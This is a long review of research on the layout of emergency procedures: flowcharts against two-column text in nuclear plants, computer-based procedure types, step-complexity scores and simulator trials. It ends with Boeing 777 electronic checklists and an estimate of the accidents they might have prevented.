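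Plants adopted conventions for showing conditions that change during a procedure. Boston Edison's *Writers' Guide for Emergency Operating Procedures*, for the Pilgrim boiling-water plant in Massachusetts, has an override table with an IF column and a THEN column. Shaded lines run down from the table beside the steps it applies to. Octagons mark the places where the crew must wait. The word WHEN introduces a condition, and the crew moves on as soon as it becomes true. In one example, operators keep the reactor's water level within a band. They leave that step by one path once enough boron has gone into the reactor, or by another if they cannot hold the level.

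If a pressurised-water plant put the pump instruction in such an override table, the crew could still act on it long after passing the original question, but someone would have to keep checking the table. Barnes and colleagues expect that an experienced operator would monitor subcooling and start the pump even with the plain chart, but they point out that the operator would be compensating for a fault in the procedure.

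### Losing the reason for a step

The same chart can also mislead a crew that follows it correctly. The line into "Start one pump in each loop" comes from the question about whether pumps are available, so a newly licensed operator might conclude that availability is the whole reason for starting one. The text version shows the full reason by joining both conditions with AND. In a full-size chart, the connection between both conditions and the action would be even harder to see because many other symbols would surround these three.

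If one operator misreads the subcooling margin and answers "yes", a colleague who knows that the pumps need subcooled water has reason to check the margin again before starting them, but a colleague who sees only the instruction in the box does not. Barnes and colleagues call this a paradox, because a correct algorithmic chart should reduce decision errors but may introduce other kinds of errors that the crew is less likely to catch.

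Design analysis cannot determine which effect is larger. The report recommends algorithmic charts where there are many decisions and few actions. Two uses in pressurised-water plants fit that description: short diagnostic charts that lead the crew to a text procedure, and Westinghouse's status trees.

Designers of a diagnostic chart have to choose an order for the questions. The psychologist Patricia Wright suggested putting the easy ones first, so that a mistake on a hard question comes late and leaves the reader close to the right answer. The flowchart designers the team interviewed liked the idea but could not always apply it, because the hardest decision in an EOP is sometimes the first one, whether the conditions for entering it exist. Wright also noted that some designers instead put unlikely possibilities early to make people consider them.

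### Lists of actions, and two columns used for detail

When a procedure is mostly a list of actions, an algorithmic chart takes up more space than a numbered list without adding information, because each action needs a box and a line to the next box. Designers can save some of that space by teaching operators that "verify" means to check whether something has happened and, if it has not, to make it happen. One box then replaces a question and an action.

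The larger drawback of flowcharts is that they hold less detail. In text, a writer can put a general instruction first and the substeps underneath. This is hard to do in an algorithmic chart, because operators learn to perform each step as they reach it and could be confused by a general step followed by its parts. Because a chart should fit on one sheet, its designer also cuts technical content that a text writer could keep by adding a page.

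Lettering large enough to read in poor light further reduces the text that fits on a page. Barnes and colleagues measure letter size by the angle a letter fills in the reader's eye. In minutes of arc, this angle is 3,438 times the letter's height divided by its distance. They take 15 minutes of arc as enough in good light and 21 in poor light. At 20 inches, the smallest letter must then be about 0.09 inches high in good light and 0.12 inches in poor light. Letters 1.4 times as high cover about twice the area, so a sheet that stays readable when the control room's lighting fails holds roughly half as much text as one sized for good light.

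Some text procedures put detail in a second column. Douglas Wieringa, who worked on the Battelle study, and David Farkas distinguish this format from the one with a response-not-obtained column. In the format for detail, the left column gives a general instruction and the right column explains how to carry it out. For the pump step, the left column might read "Start one pump in each loop", and the right might list the checks and switches for each pump. An experienced operator can work from the left column alone, and a newer one can look across for help.

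The two formats look almost the same on the page, but their right-hand columns serve different purposes. A response-not-obtained column gives a different action to take when something has gone wrong, while a details column describes the same action more fully. An operator trained on one format could easily misuse the other, either by ignoring the right-hand column until a check fails or by performing contingency actions as though they were explanations. A procedure that needs both kinds of help has to put one of them elsewhere, such as in substeps or on the facing page.

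A flowchart has no right-hand column or facing page, but designers can imitate the response-not-obtained layout that operators already know from two-column text by always running the expected path downwards and the contingencies to the right. In most of the charts that Barnes and colleagues examined, however, designers had bent the paths to save space and lost that cue. Barnes and colleagues rely on training to supply the detail that a flowchart omits. They recommend that plants have a less experienced operator read the chart aloud in trials, since the people who draw and check it may not notice what is missing.

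### Big-picture flowcharts

General Electric's boiling-water plants adopted flowcharts to solve a different problem. Crews had trouble keeping their place when they ran several procedures at once from bound notebooks. Big-picture flowcharts put those procedures side by side on one sheet. The owners' group wrote the fourth revision of its guidelines with conversion to flowcharts in mind, although plants could still choose their own format.

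To fit everything on the sheet, the designers gave up much of what makes an algorithmic chart useful for decisions. Barnes and colleagues drew part of one procedure as both an algorithmic chart and a big-picture chart. In this part, the crew lowers the water level in the reactor vessel by cutting off most sources of water, and restores the supply when any of three conditions holds: reactor power falls below 6 per cent, the level drops below a set mark, or the relief valves stay shut while the pressure around the vessel is low. The algorithmic chart put the conditions in separate questions and took two pages, while the big-picture chart put them all in a single box and took one.

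The columns also have few exits. Each step is usually a further measure for a condition the previous step did not control, and the crew stops when the condition is stable. This makes the charts quick to scan. Operators can look ahead, look back for override steps that still apply, and move between columns without losing their place.

A single step can combine too many conditions. In one plant's chart, a step has operators slowly add water to the reactor vessel until certain conditions are met. It lists three conditions, two of which contain an AND, but it is unclear whether one is enough or all three are needed. Barnes and colleagues thought the step would be much easier to understand as a series of single questions.

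Placekeeping improved, but the crew still had to do several things at once. Operators had as many as eight paths to monitor and had to decide for themselves which one mattered most. One examiner used the term "tunnel vision" for becoming absorbed in one path and neglecting the others. None of the charts the team examined had a way to alert a reader to this. All the Battelle scientists except the one who knew EOPs thought it humanly impossible to do more than one of these tasks at a time, and they expected a reader without further guidance to finish the left-hand column before starting the next.

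Yet Barnes and colleagues concluded that the charts "appear to work". Trained operators watch the main readings and turn to the path for whichever one is furthest from normal. The reading also shows them roughly how far down the path they should be, because the later steps are for worse values. On this explanation, the design depends on the operators' knowledge, which may be why newcomers could not see how anyone would use the charts. It also implies that the format would suit a crew badly if stress or inexperience kept them from comparing the paths. To reduce this risk, the report suggests adding more points where operators can pause a path. It also recommends testing charts for this problem before use, with scenarios that introduce a second fault once the crew is fully occupied with the first.

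The sheets were also hard to handle. The largest that the team saw measured about 50 by 36 inches, so six of them would need 75 square feet of table, more than most control rooms had. Operators stacked the sheets and shuffled through them "like a deck of cards", as one designer put it. When the sheets are stacked, the crew loses the overview that the chart was meant to provide and again has some of the problem it had with the notebook.

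To save space, some designers moved cautions to the edge of the sheet and left only a number in the path. Barnes and colleagues advise against this because a busy operator may not look the caution up, or may return to the wrong place afterwards. They would repeat a caution in the path wherever it applies, unless it is too large. Boston Edison chose numbered cautions for Pilgrim, with the full text around the edge of the chart.

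Flowcharts are also harder to correct than text procedures, where a small change may mean retyping a page. One designer taped temporary changes to the chart and another laminated them on top, but neither was satisfied because the additions cluttered the page and drew undue attention. Barnes and colleagues worried that plant staff would therefore put off necessary corrections, leaving crews to follow charts with known mistakes.

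### Layouts that depend on a screen

A computer can change its display as the plant changes, which removes some of the limits of a large sheet. Even so, most designers of computerised procedures who tried flowcharts and logic diagrams went back to text, according to Jung, who works for the Korean utility that runs the APR1400 reactors. An early Korean system, adapted from one developed at the Halden research project in Norway, divided procedures into such small instructions that operators had to click through too many.

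The APR1400 design now uses a hybrid that Jung calls a Flowlogic diagram. Arrows connect the main instructions, as in a flowchart. When an instruction depends on several conditions, they are grouped beneath it and joined by AND or OR. For the pump step, subcooling and pump availability would appear together under the instruction that depends on them, so the operator could see the reason for it while still answering one question at a time. The contingency steps, which would fill the right-hand column on paper, stay hidden until a check fails and a button becomes active. This saves space, but the operator no longer sees the alternative next to the expected result. Jung reports that the diagram was judged useful and went into service, but gives no test results.

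*Development of Integrated Dynamic Emergency Operating Procedure with Hierarchical Structure* (Kang and Lee, 2023) describes a more radical redesign that gives up the fixed sequence. It breaks the existing procedures into tasks and arranges them by safety function, system and component. Operators can set the priority of the tasks themselves, keep the order of the old procedure, or leave the priority to a program that predicts how the plant will behave.

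Kang and Lee describe a later version in *Conceptual design of dynamic emergency operating procedural system for NPPs*, which aims to reduce the repetition in paper procedures. They analysed a set based on Westinghouse's and found that 19 of the 22 steps in the entry procedure were tasks common to most of the other procedures. Their system separates every step into a condition and an action, compares the conditions with live plant data, and displays only the tasks that are needed. The screen has columns for conditions, systems and components. For example, the checks on valves, pumps and flow for emergency water injection are grouped under one block for the injection system, and that block is linked to the two safety functions the system serves, core cooling and coolant inventory.

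For the pump step, this design would answer both of the 1989 objections to flowcharts. The software would keep checking subcooling after the crew had moved to other work, and when the margin recovered it would display the instruction with its condition and purpose. But the crew would then rely on the software to identify which tasks apply. If a sensor failed or a writer had entered the wrong condition, a task could be missing with no sign of it on the screen, whereas a paper procedure would still show the step. Some tasks, such as isolating a broken steam generator, also depend on a diagnosis of the accident, and the design assumes that a separate AI module can supply a reliable one. This partly brings back the dependence on diagnosis that symptom-based procedures were meant to reduce.

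In *Development and Initial Evaluation of a Prototype Dynamic Emergency Operating Procedure System*, Kang, Koo and Lee (2025) dropped the response-not-obtained column and tested their prototype on a simulator. In 21 runs, seven graduate students in nuclear engineering handled a coolant leak with paper procedures, with the new task display alone, and with the task display plus graphics of the plant's condition.

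| Measure (average) | Paper | Task display only | Task display and graphics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 24 min 8 s | 13 min 16 s | 12 min 30 s |
| Workload (lower is better) | 5.6 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-rated awareness of the situation | 12.9 | 23.3 | 27.7 |
| Awareness tested by questions (1.0 is perfect) | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Both versions of the system showed a statistically significant improvement over paper on the first three measures, but only the version with graphics did so on the questions about the plant's state. So the task display alone made the students faster and more confident that they understood the situation, without clearly improving their answers about it.

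The students were not licensed operators, and Kang and colleagues did not report how many errors they made. The software also did much of the plant monitoring and task selection, so the time saved cannot be credited to the hierarchical layout. The test did not include the system's main failure risk, selecting the wrong task or leaving one out.

Barnes and colleagues had even less evidence in 1989. They called their techniques hypotheses and used the last part of their second volume to encourage designers to experiment. Their analysis leads to at least one testable prediction, that a flowchart made up of single questions should reduce errors on steps with many conditions but do little or nothing for steps that only list actions.

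## Experiments on the layout of nuclear procedures

The early studies that supported flowcharts, such as Kammann's on dialling instructions and Wright's on logic trees, used simple tasks with no time pressure. Reactor crews have to work quickly while the plant's readings keep changing, so a layout that helps someone dial a number may make no difference to a crew.

In 1988 Desaulniers and colleagues ran two experiments with a task closer to handling a real fault. The NRC's *Computer-Based Procedure Systems* (2000), a review of research on on-screen procedures, describes both. Participants diagnosed a malfunction in a Space Shuttle system from instructions in text, longer text or a flowchart, all shown in a window six lines high. They were most accurate with the flowchart and finished individual steps faster with it, but they did not finish the whole task faster.

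The second experiment added a window twice as high. With more lines visible, people did better with text and worse with the flowchart. Their errors suggested that they lost their place on the larger chart, whereas the extra lines of text helped them see how a step fitted in. This raises doubts about General Electric's big-picture flowcharts. It also means that an advantage found on a small screen may not hold on a large sheet.

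### Two on-screen flowcharts compared

*An ergonomics study of computerized emergency operating procedures* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2008) tested layout with actual EOPs. Forty people carried out two procedures, one more complex than the other, on a simulated computer system with two display styles. Style A combined a one-dimensional flowchart, which shows steps in a single line, with a two-dimensional one, which also spreads out the branches. Style B combined a two-dimensional flowchart with a success logic tree, a diagram of the conditions that must hold for a goal to be met.

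Participants made more errors on the complex procedure and when they had less training. After practice, they made significantly more errors with style B, the logic tree, than with style A, but took about as long with either. Unfamiliarity with the tree probably does not explain this difference, since participants had practised. The tree may be harder to act on because it is arranged by goals, and the operator has to convert it into a sequence of actions.

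Both styles included a two-dimensional flowchart, so the experiment compares what accompanied the flowchart. It does not test whether a flowchart is better than text.

*Influence of step complexity and presentation style on step performance* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2009) examines individual steps. It again reports forty participants and the same two styles, so it may be a second analysis of the same experiment. To compare steps, the researchers scored the complexity of each one using a measure based on entropy, which is how varied or irregular something is.

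### Scoring the complexity of a step

Park, Jung and colleagues (2000) at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute had already worked out an entropy score for EOPs in *Development of the Step Complexity Measure for Emergency Operating Procedures*. They took the score from software engineering, where entropy indicates how hard a program is to understand. They chart the actions in a step as boxes joined by lines, then put boxes with the same number of lines going in and the same number coming out into one class. If *p* is the share of boxes in a class, the entropy is the sum over all classes of −*p* log₂ *p*.

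In one of their examples, a chart has seven boxes. One has no lines in and two out, four have one in and one out, one has two in and two out, and the last has two in and none out. The shares are 1/7, 4/7, 1/7 and 1/7:

```
H = 3 × (1/7 × log₂ 7) + 4/7 × log₂ (7/4)
  = 1.203 + 0.461
  = 1.664
```

Another chart of seven boxes has three boxes in one class and each of the other four in its own class. It scores 2.128. The higher score means the chart is less regular, so a reader can rely less on repeated patterns.

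This calculation gives the score for the step's logic. To score the amount of action, Park and colleagues instead group boxes that connect to the same other boxes, which gives the first chart a score of 2.236. They do the same with a diagram of the readings and switches that the operator needs to get a score for information. They then multiply each of the three scores by a weight, square the results, add them and take the square root. *A study on the identification of cognitive complexity factors* (2004), by Park, Jeong and Jung, sets the weights at 0.326 for information, 0.296 for logic and 0.378 for the amount of action.

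The Korean team checked the score against experienced operators, which few studies of procedures have done. Twenty-six people with senior operator licences and more than ten years in control rooms rated the workload of 25 steps, and the score accounted for about 68 per cent of the variation in their average ratings. The team also videoed 24 crews in 112 simulator training sessions. *The step complexity measure* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2002) uses 1,340 step times from these recordings to calculate average times for 120 steps, and the score accounted for about 72 per cent of the variation in those averages.

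One of the timed steps concerns the coolant pumps. If the pressurizer pressure is low and the safety injection signal is on, the crew stops one pump in each loop. If subcooling is also too low, the crew stops all the pumps. This step scores 1.603, for which the fitted line predicts 27 seconds. The crews averaged 29.5 seconds, with a standard deviation of 22 seconds. Part of the spread arose because some crews' pumps were already off, so they only had to confirm it.

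Xu and colleagues found that complexity predicted the time for a step well but errors only partly. The close match with time is not very surprising, since steps with more actions take longer. Participants' questionnaire answers suggested that other human factors contributed to the errors. Display style affected both the errors and the time for a step. It had not significantly affected time in 2008, which may be because differences on single steps cancel out over a whole procedure.

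The Korean score depends on the actions and information in a step, so the pump step gets the same score in two columns as in a flowchart. The score cannot show which layout is better, but a researcher could use it to check whether a layout helps more as steps get harder, which Barnes and colleagues predicted for flowcharts.

The team later found the score incomplete, because times changed much more on some steps than on others between training sessions and licensing examinations, in which operators are presumably under more stress. In *A study on the development of a novel task complexity measure* (2005), Park and Jung added how much an operator must know about the plant's systems and how hard it is to settle on a criterion for a decision, as when a step asks whether pressure is "stable". The new score accounted for about 78 per cent of the variation in average time on 38 tasks. Pang and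 Dai (2025), in *Research on Task Complexity Measurements in Human—Computer Interaction*, argue that entropy still does not measure the work of interacting with a screen well, and add a software measure of effort to cover it.

### Paper against screen

More studies have compared paper with a screen than have compared one layout with another, and several used working operators. The NRC's review describes three in some detail. (In the table, "fewer" and "slower" are relative to paper.)

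| Trial | Participants | Errors on screen | Speed on screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuosheng plant, Taiwan, 1990 | Professional operators, 6 crews and then 12 | About half as many | Faster in 16 of 18 responses measured |
| Halden project, Norway, 1990 | 14 reactor operators | Slightly more, not significant | Slower to find the procedure |
| North Carolina State University, 1995 | 8 pairs of licensed operators | About half as many in accidents | Slower to start in accidents, no clear difference in finishing |

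At Kuosheng, a boiling-water plant, Spurgin and colleagues compared paper flowcharts with a computer system that tracked the EOPs for the shift supervisor. Crews using the flowcharts failed to recover from 65 per cent of their errors, compared with 27 per cent for crews using the computer. The most likely error with the flowcharts was misreading a statement in the procedure, which fits the warning by Barnes and colleagues about charts that put several conditions in one symbol. With the computer, errors were most likely to come from communication with the operators at the control boards. In one simulated leak, the water level was below the top of the fuel for 325 seconds with the flowcharts and 92.5 seconds with the computer.

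These differences are large, but the trial was not a fair one. Spurgin and colleagues told the computer crews to follow the system word for word and gave the flowchart crews no such instruction. They counted any departure from the system's path as an error. Neither group had much experience with its procedures. One flowchart crew studied the charts beforehand and used the plant computer to display the important readings, and it responded about as quickly as the crews with the new system. Some of the computer's advantage may therefore have come from the other flowchart crews' unfamiliarity with their charts.

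The NRC's *Evaluation of the Computerized Procedures Manual II (COPMA II)* (1995), written by S. A. Converse, describes a North Carolina trial of a screen that showed a list of instructions in one pane and a flowchart overview in another. Each pair of operators, one of them a senior operator, ran a scaled-down reactor facility through a small leak and a broken steam generator tube, using paper for one accident and the screen for the other. Operators made fewer errors with the screen overall, but the whole improvement came from the leak, where the error rate was four times as high on paper. Error rates for the broken tube were not significantly different.

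Converse defined an error as any departure from a set order of steps. Several operators remarked that the screen, unlike paper, did not let them look ahead at later steps. Each look ahead on paper could therefore count as an error, although looking ahead is sensible. Converse acknowledged that this might explain the difference in errors. The study did not measure how well the operators controlled the plant or understood its state, so its results cannot show how many of the errors would have mattered.

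The Halden operators used an earlier version of the same system. They may have been slow because they had not learned to trust the computer and spent time checking its output.

A Japanese trial changed the layout less between paper and screen. Its system displayed the highest-priority procedure as a flowchart in the same form as the paper one, and ten crews made about half as many errors with it as with paper. But the system also had displays to help crews diagnose the event, which may explain some of the improvement. O'Hara, Higgins and Stubler, in *Computerization of Nuclear Power Plant Emergency Operating Procedures*, summarise the research as showing faster work and fewer errors in moving through procedures, but say the studies were often too poorly documented or too weak in method to generalise from.

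Observing crews in simulators helps explain why the results vary. When Roth and O'Hara watched crews train with an on-screen text procedure, supervisors could work through it almost alone because they had the readings in front of them. They asked the board operators for less, which gave those operators more time to watch the plant. Some board operators felt cut off from the procedure and wanted to know which step the supervisor was on. Supervisors occasionally ended up in the wrong part of the procedure because the software had simplified a judgement, such as whether pressure was decreasing, but they usually recovered quickly. These crews already knew the paper procedures and the reasons behind them, and the study did not establish whether crews trained only on the screen would catch such mistakes equally well.

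In France, an early version of the on-screen procedures for the N4 reactors took operators through a flowchart one question at a time. The computer compared each yes or no with its own answer and highlighted any disagreement. This caught individual slips, but Jeffroy and Charron found that operators easily lost the overall view. They could not readily see the path they had taken or the consequences of an answer, and some reset the procedure to find out how they had reached a step. Barnes and colleagues had expected similar problems from single-question charts on paper, and a screen that shows only part of the chart at a time makes them worse. The designers later resolved the problems in the N4 procedures.

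### How much the screen should do

Computer-based procedures range from scanned pages to software that operates the plant. Standard 1786 of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) sorts them into three types, which *Review of Computerized Procedure Guidelines for Nuclear Power Plant Control Rooms* (Gertman, Le Blanc and Boring, 2011) describes by capability.

| Capability | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
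|---|---|---|---|
| Show the procedure, with links between its parts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Show live plant data inside the steps | No | Yes | Yes |
| Work out whether a step's conditions are met | No | Yes | Yes |
| Link to displays and controls on a separate system | No | Yes | Yes |
| Operate equipment from inside the procedure | No | No | Yes |
| Run a preset sequence of steps when the operator commands it | No | No | Yes |

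For a step that restarts a coolant pump if subcooling is adequate, a Type 1 system displays the text of the step, and the operator finds the subcooling margin on the control board. A Type 2 system displays the margin in the step, marks the condition as met and links to the pump's controls. A Type 3 system puts the start button in the step itself.

*A Comparison of Three Types of Computer-Based Procedures* (Hall, Boring and colleagues, 2023) reports the first experiment to compare all three types. The experiment randomly assigned 27 people, 10 to Type 1, 8 to Type 2 and 9 to Type 3. Most were interns at Idaho National Laboratory, and 19 had no experience of nuclear operations. After a training video and a few minutes' practice, each participant started up the plant three times and handled a loss of feedwater three times on a simplified reactor simulator.

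Participants reported less workload as the system did more, rating it 5.78 on a ten-point scale with Type 1, 5.08 with Type 2 and 4.67 with Type 3. Only the differences between Type 1 and the other two were statistically significant. Type 2 had the fewest reactor trips, and its users rated their awareness of the situation during startup higher than Type 3 users did. Hall and colleagues suggest that Type 2 may be the "sweet spot", since people get the data they need but still operate the plant themselves.

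The evidence for a sweet spot is weak. Hall and colleagues combined the trip counts from both scenarios. A trip during startup is a failure, but participants were supposed to shut the reactor down in the loss of feedwater, so fewer trips are not necessarily better there. The statistical tests also treated about 150 trials from 27 people as separate observations, which makes chance differences look more reliable than they are. The clearest benefits of Type 2, such as more revenue from generated power, came during startup, a routine task. In the emergency, the only significant difference in the simulator's records was that Type 3 users took fewer actions than Type 1 users, an average of 34 versus 54.

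Hall and colleagues note that earlier research on the same simulator found that results from students generalise well to licensed operators. This is some reassurance about using students, but the groups were still small.

*Effects of Automation for Emergency Operating Procedures on Human Performance* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a Chinese experiment in which 20 students of nuclear engineering and related subjects handled a simulated broken steam generator tube using three procedure formats. These were paper, images of the same pages on a screen with links, and a system that also brought up the readings and controls for the current step. To measure awareness, the researchers froze the simulation at random moments and asked questions about the plant, instead of having the students rate their own awareness.

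The students' workload and awareness both fell with more automation. Compared with paper, the page images lowered the average score on questions about current conditions by 0.09, and live data lowered it by 0.19. On questions about what the plant would do next, live data lowered the score by 0.18, while the page images made no significant difference.

Kang, Koo and Lee found a clear gain over paper on similar questions, but only when their task display also had graphics of the plant's condition. The system in the Chinese experiment selected the readings for each step, so the students had less need to look for information themselves. A screen may therefore help people understand an emergency if it displays the whole plant, but hinder them if it displays only what the next step requires. Neither experiment was designed to test this. In an older trial, operators whose system chose procedures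 for them reported that they thought less and acted as "switch-turners".

In *Computer-Based Procedures Among Older Adults*, Hall, Velazquez and colleagues (2025) used the simplified simulator with an older group because the nuclear workforce is ageing. Rødsethol, McDonald and Eitrheim, at the Norwegian institute that developed the earlier Halden systems, tried a new on-screen procedure with licensed operators in a simulator. They are interested in small modular reactors, several of which may be run at once from one control room, and they wanted to develop the design and gather first impressions.

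### Two columns against a flowchart

No experiment appears to have given licensed crews the same emergencies with both two-column text and a flowchart. This is the central gap in the evidence, because American plants chose between these two layouts in the 1980s. In its discussion of presentation format, the NRC's review describes only one direct comparison of flowcharts with text, the pair of Space Shuttle experiments. The Kuosheng crews used flowcharts, but the comparison was with a computer system, and Xu and colleagues compared flowcharts with other flowcharts.

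Comparing plants that already use different layouts would not isolate the effect of layout. In the United States, layout tends to vary with reactor type, so the crews also differ in their training and in the accidents they prepare for.

A fair trial would compare one procedure written in both layouts, with the same technical detail, and every crew would be equally well trained in the layout it would use. The procedure would need steps of different complexity to test the prediction about flowcharts, and the measure of error should not penalise reading ahead. The trial would also need many crews. The Kuosheng trial had six crews in each group, and the NRC's reviewers thought that differences between crews might account for some of the apparent effect of the procedures.

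## Electronic checklists: replayed accidents and simulator tests

Boeing began work on an electronic checklist in the 1980s, after research by the company and others found that crews' mistakes with procedures had contributed to a substantial number of accidents. *Commercial Aircraft Electronic Checklists* (Myers, 2016) cites an FAA count of 37 major accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which improper checklist use was a probable cause or a contributing factor. *Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists* (Boorman, 2001), a Boeing study, reports that the main aim was to prevent the errors crews make with paper checklists. Faster completion and lower workload were secondary benefits. The designers also wanted to avoid adding any new kind of error, which is much harder to verify.

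The checklist went into service on the Boeing 777, and by 2001 27 operators were flying 320 of these aircraft.

### How the Boeing 777 checklist works

Boorman lists fifteen errors that crews make with paper checklists, with the feature of the 777 that addresses each. These are the main ones.

| Error with paper | Feature on the Boeing 777 |
|---|---|
| Skipping a line | A box marks the current line and jumps to any incomplete one. "CHECKLIST COMPLETE" appears only when every line is done |
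| Losing the place after an interruption | The display keeps the place when the crew returns |
| Moving the wrong switch, or calling a line done when it is not | A sensed item turns green only when the aircraft detects the required state |
| Opening the wrong non-normal checklist | A fault message puts the matching checklist in a queue |
| Leaving a non-normal checklist unfinished | The queue lists it, and an amber "NON-NORMAL" indication stays on |
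| Following the wrong branch | The box moves to the correct branch, and the other branch turns cyan |
| Forgetting steps due later in the flight | The system attaches them to the approach or landing checklist |
| Forgetting notes and new limits | The system collects them, and pilots must review them to complete the approach checklist |
| Doing conflicting steps from several related checklists | One checklist holds the correct steps, and the system suppresses the others |
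| Omitting every normal checklist for a phase of flight | Not prevented |

If a hydraulic system fails in cruise, a fault message appears and its checklist joins the queue. When a pilot opens the checklist, a box marks the first line. If that line calls for switching off a pump, the pilot moves the switch, the line turns green and the box moves down. If no sensor can confirm the next line, the pilot marks it done with a cursor. At a decision, the box goes to the branch that applies, and the other branch stays readable in cyan. The steps for lowering the landing gear without the failed system reappear in the checklist used before landing, so the pilots do not have to remember them in the meantime.

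Some of these features need only a record of which lines are complete, so a tablet with no connection to the aircraft could provide them. The green lines and the automatic queue also need data from the aircraft, so they are only as reliable as its sensors and alerts. Etherington, Kramer and colleagues point out in *Impact of Advanced Synoptics and Simplified Checklists during Aircraft Systems Failures* that a failure with no alert does not bring up its checklist, so the crew has to find the checklist by hand, as they would in a paper handbook.

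Pilots can override a line or do the checklists in a different order, although the usual advice is not to. They still move the switches themselves, so in the nuclear standard's terms the 777 is closer to a Type 2 system than a Type 3.

Airbus's Electronic Centralised Aircraft Monitor (ECAM) instead combines alerts with the actions they call for. Completed lines disappear from the display, so the crew can easily see which actions remain but not which it has already done.

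Myers reports that airlines can modify Boeing's electronic checklists but not Airbus's. Some Airbus checklists leave out non-normal situations or cover them incompletely, so crews supplement or replace them with paper. Moving between screen and paper adds to their mental workload and gives them more chances to make a mistake. An airline captain whom Myers consulted blamed some of the gaps on slow software updates. Boeing crews also carry paper checklists in case the display fails, but these have the same items as the screen.

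The UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) considers that the best design for an electronic checklist depends on the rest of the flight deck, its approach to automation, and the pilots' training and workload. The CAA based its guidance partly on observing airline flights.

### Replaying 81 accidents

To estimate how many accidents an electronic checklist might have prevented, Boorman searched records from late 1978 to 2001 for accidents involving Western-built jets with at least 100 seats, or cargo aircraft of similar size. Boorman included only aircraft with two-pilot flight decks, because Boeing had no basis for predicting how a crew of three would use the display. Boorman first reviewed several hundred accidents, then carefully analyzed the 81 in which a checklist error might have occurred.

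Two Boeing employees then judged each accident together. They first estimated the probability that a checklist error had happened at all, *P*e. If the report documented an error clearly, *P*e was 1. If an error was only probable, they set it between 0.40 and 0.75, and if another explanation was equally plausible, they set it to 0. Next they imagined the accident again with an electronic checklist in the cockpit and estimated the probability, *P*v, that it would have prevented the accident, assuming the error had occurred. The credit for each accident was the product of the two:

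```
credit = Pe × Pv
total  = sum of the credits over all accidents
```

In an invented example, an accident with a documented error and a 0.9 chance of prevention adds 0.9 to the total. One with a probable error, weighted 0.5, and a 0.6 chance of prevention adds 0.3. The total is therefore an expected number of accidents prevented, not a count of particular accidents.

The judges did this for three designs, of which only the middle one existed at the time.

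| Design | What it can do | Accidents prevented (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Not connected to the aircraft | Tracks lines and branches, but pilots choose the checklist from menus and mark every line themselves | 8.3 |
| Connected (Boeing 777) | Adds sensed items and automatic queueing | 15.2 |
| Connected, with alerts | Also warns the crew if the take-off or landing checklist is incomplete | 19.5 |

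On these estimates, tracking alone provides a little over half the benefit of the 777's design. The connection to the aircraft adds 6.9 accidents to the estimated benefit, and one further feature, the warning about an incomplete checklist, adds 4.3. Myers regards the checklists on later Boeing aircraft as examples of the third design.

Boorman describes two of the accidents in detail. In Houston in 1996, the captain of a DC-9 read the approach checklist but skipped the item for setting the hydraulic pumps to high. Without enough hydraulic flow, neither the flaps nor the landing gear extended normally. At 500 feet the aircraft was still doing 216 knots, far too fast, and landing gear warnings were sounding. The pilots were too busy controlling the aircraft to work out what the warnings meant. They never started the landing checklist, and when the first officer questioned the landing, the captain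 took over and landed with the wheels up. Everyone got out safely.

With the 777's display, the box would have stayed on the hydraulics line, and Boorman concludes that this would have averted the whole sequence. That seems right for the skipped line, provided the captain used the display as intended. The third design's extra warning might not have helped if the crew had got as far as the landing, since they had already failed to take in several others.

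The Detroit accident of 1987 killed 154 people on board an MD-80 and two on the ground. The crew made communication and navigation errors while taxiing, and the resulting distractions led them to skip the taxi checklist. The first officer later read the before-take-off checklist, which came next in the sequence. Only the taxi checklist included the flaps, which the crew had not set, and the take-off warning system that should have alerted them did not work. The 777's display always offers the next checklist in sequence, so it would have shown the taxi checklist instead, with the flaps line incomplete until the flaps were in position. Boorman concludes that this would very probably have prevented the accident.

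Both cases involve normal checklists, in which the correct action was never in doubt. They provide little evidence about emergencies, in which a crew may have to decide whether the checklist applies.

Boorman acknowledges that the judges were not impartial. One trained airline pilots to use the 777's checklist, and the other was an expert in its design. No one tested their probability estimates by experiment, and the totals depend directly on those estimates. If the judges overestimated every chance of prevention by a third, the 15.2 accidents become 11.4. The true number could also be higher, because the search probably missed some accidents with checklist errors and excluded accidents involving three-person crews. Boorman did not estimate what better training or a change in airline policy would have achieved in the same accidents.

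A bigger problem is that the replay estimates the design's benefits but not its harms. Each accident adds between 0 and 1 to the formula, so none can lower the total. If the display would have led another crew into a mistake they did not make with paper, the resulting accident is not among the 81 because it never happened.

### The 46 per cent figure

Publications on electronic checklists often say that the 777's design cut errors by 46 per cent compared with paper. Myers traces the figure to an unpublished Boeing simulator study, which Boorman mentioned in a 2000 conference paper. *Digital vs Paper-Based Checklists in High Performance Single Pilot Aircraft* (Barron, 2022) takes it from a medical review and presents it as the result of introducing the checklist on the 777, as if Boeing had measured errors in service. Without the study, nobody outside Boeing can tell what counted as an error,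 how many crews took part or which emergencies they faced. The figure is plausible, given how many paper errors the design blocks, but it is weak evidence for the size of the effect.

### Paper and screen in a military trainer

Barron also ran a small experiment and described its methods in full. The New Zealand air force trains its pilots in the T-6C Texan II, which has no autopilot and often carries only one pilot. An outside review in 2017 found that the 250-page paper handbook created an unnecessary risk, partly because a pilot has to hold it in one hand while flying with the other. Barron, an instructor on the aircraft, developed a tablet version. It draws a magenta box round the current step, turns finished steps green, takes the pilot down the chosen branch and does not allow steps out of order. It is not connected to the aircraft, so it resembles the first of Boorman's three designs.

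Twenty pilots flew two emergencies in a simulator, ten with the handbook and ten with the tablet. In one, the landing gear would not come down, and the checklist was long and confusing. In the other, one of two avionics computers failed while the pilot was in cloud and had to hold a fixed altitude and heading.

| Average | Paper | Tablet |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find the checklist, landing gear | 56 s | 17 s |
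| Time to find the checklist, computer | 69 s | 14 s |
| Time to complete it, landing gear | 906 s | 701 s |
| Time to complete it, computer | 204 s | 210 s |
| Lost the place (total cases) | 17 | 0 |
| Did a step out of sequence (total cases) | 8 | 0 |

The differences in finding time were statistically significant, but the differences in completion time were not. Pilots also rated their workload lower with the tablet, typically 2 to 3 on a ten-point scale, compared with 5 for paper.

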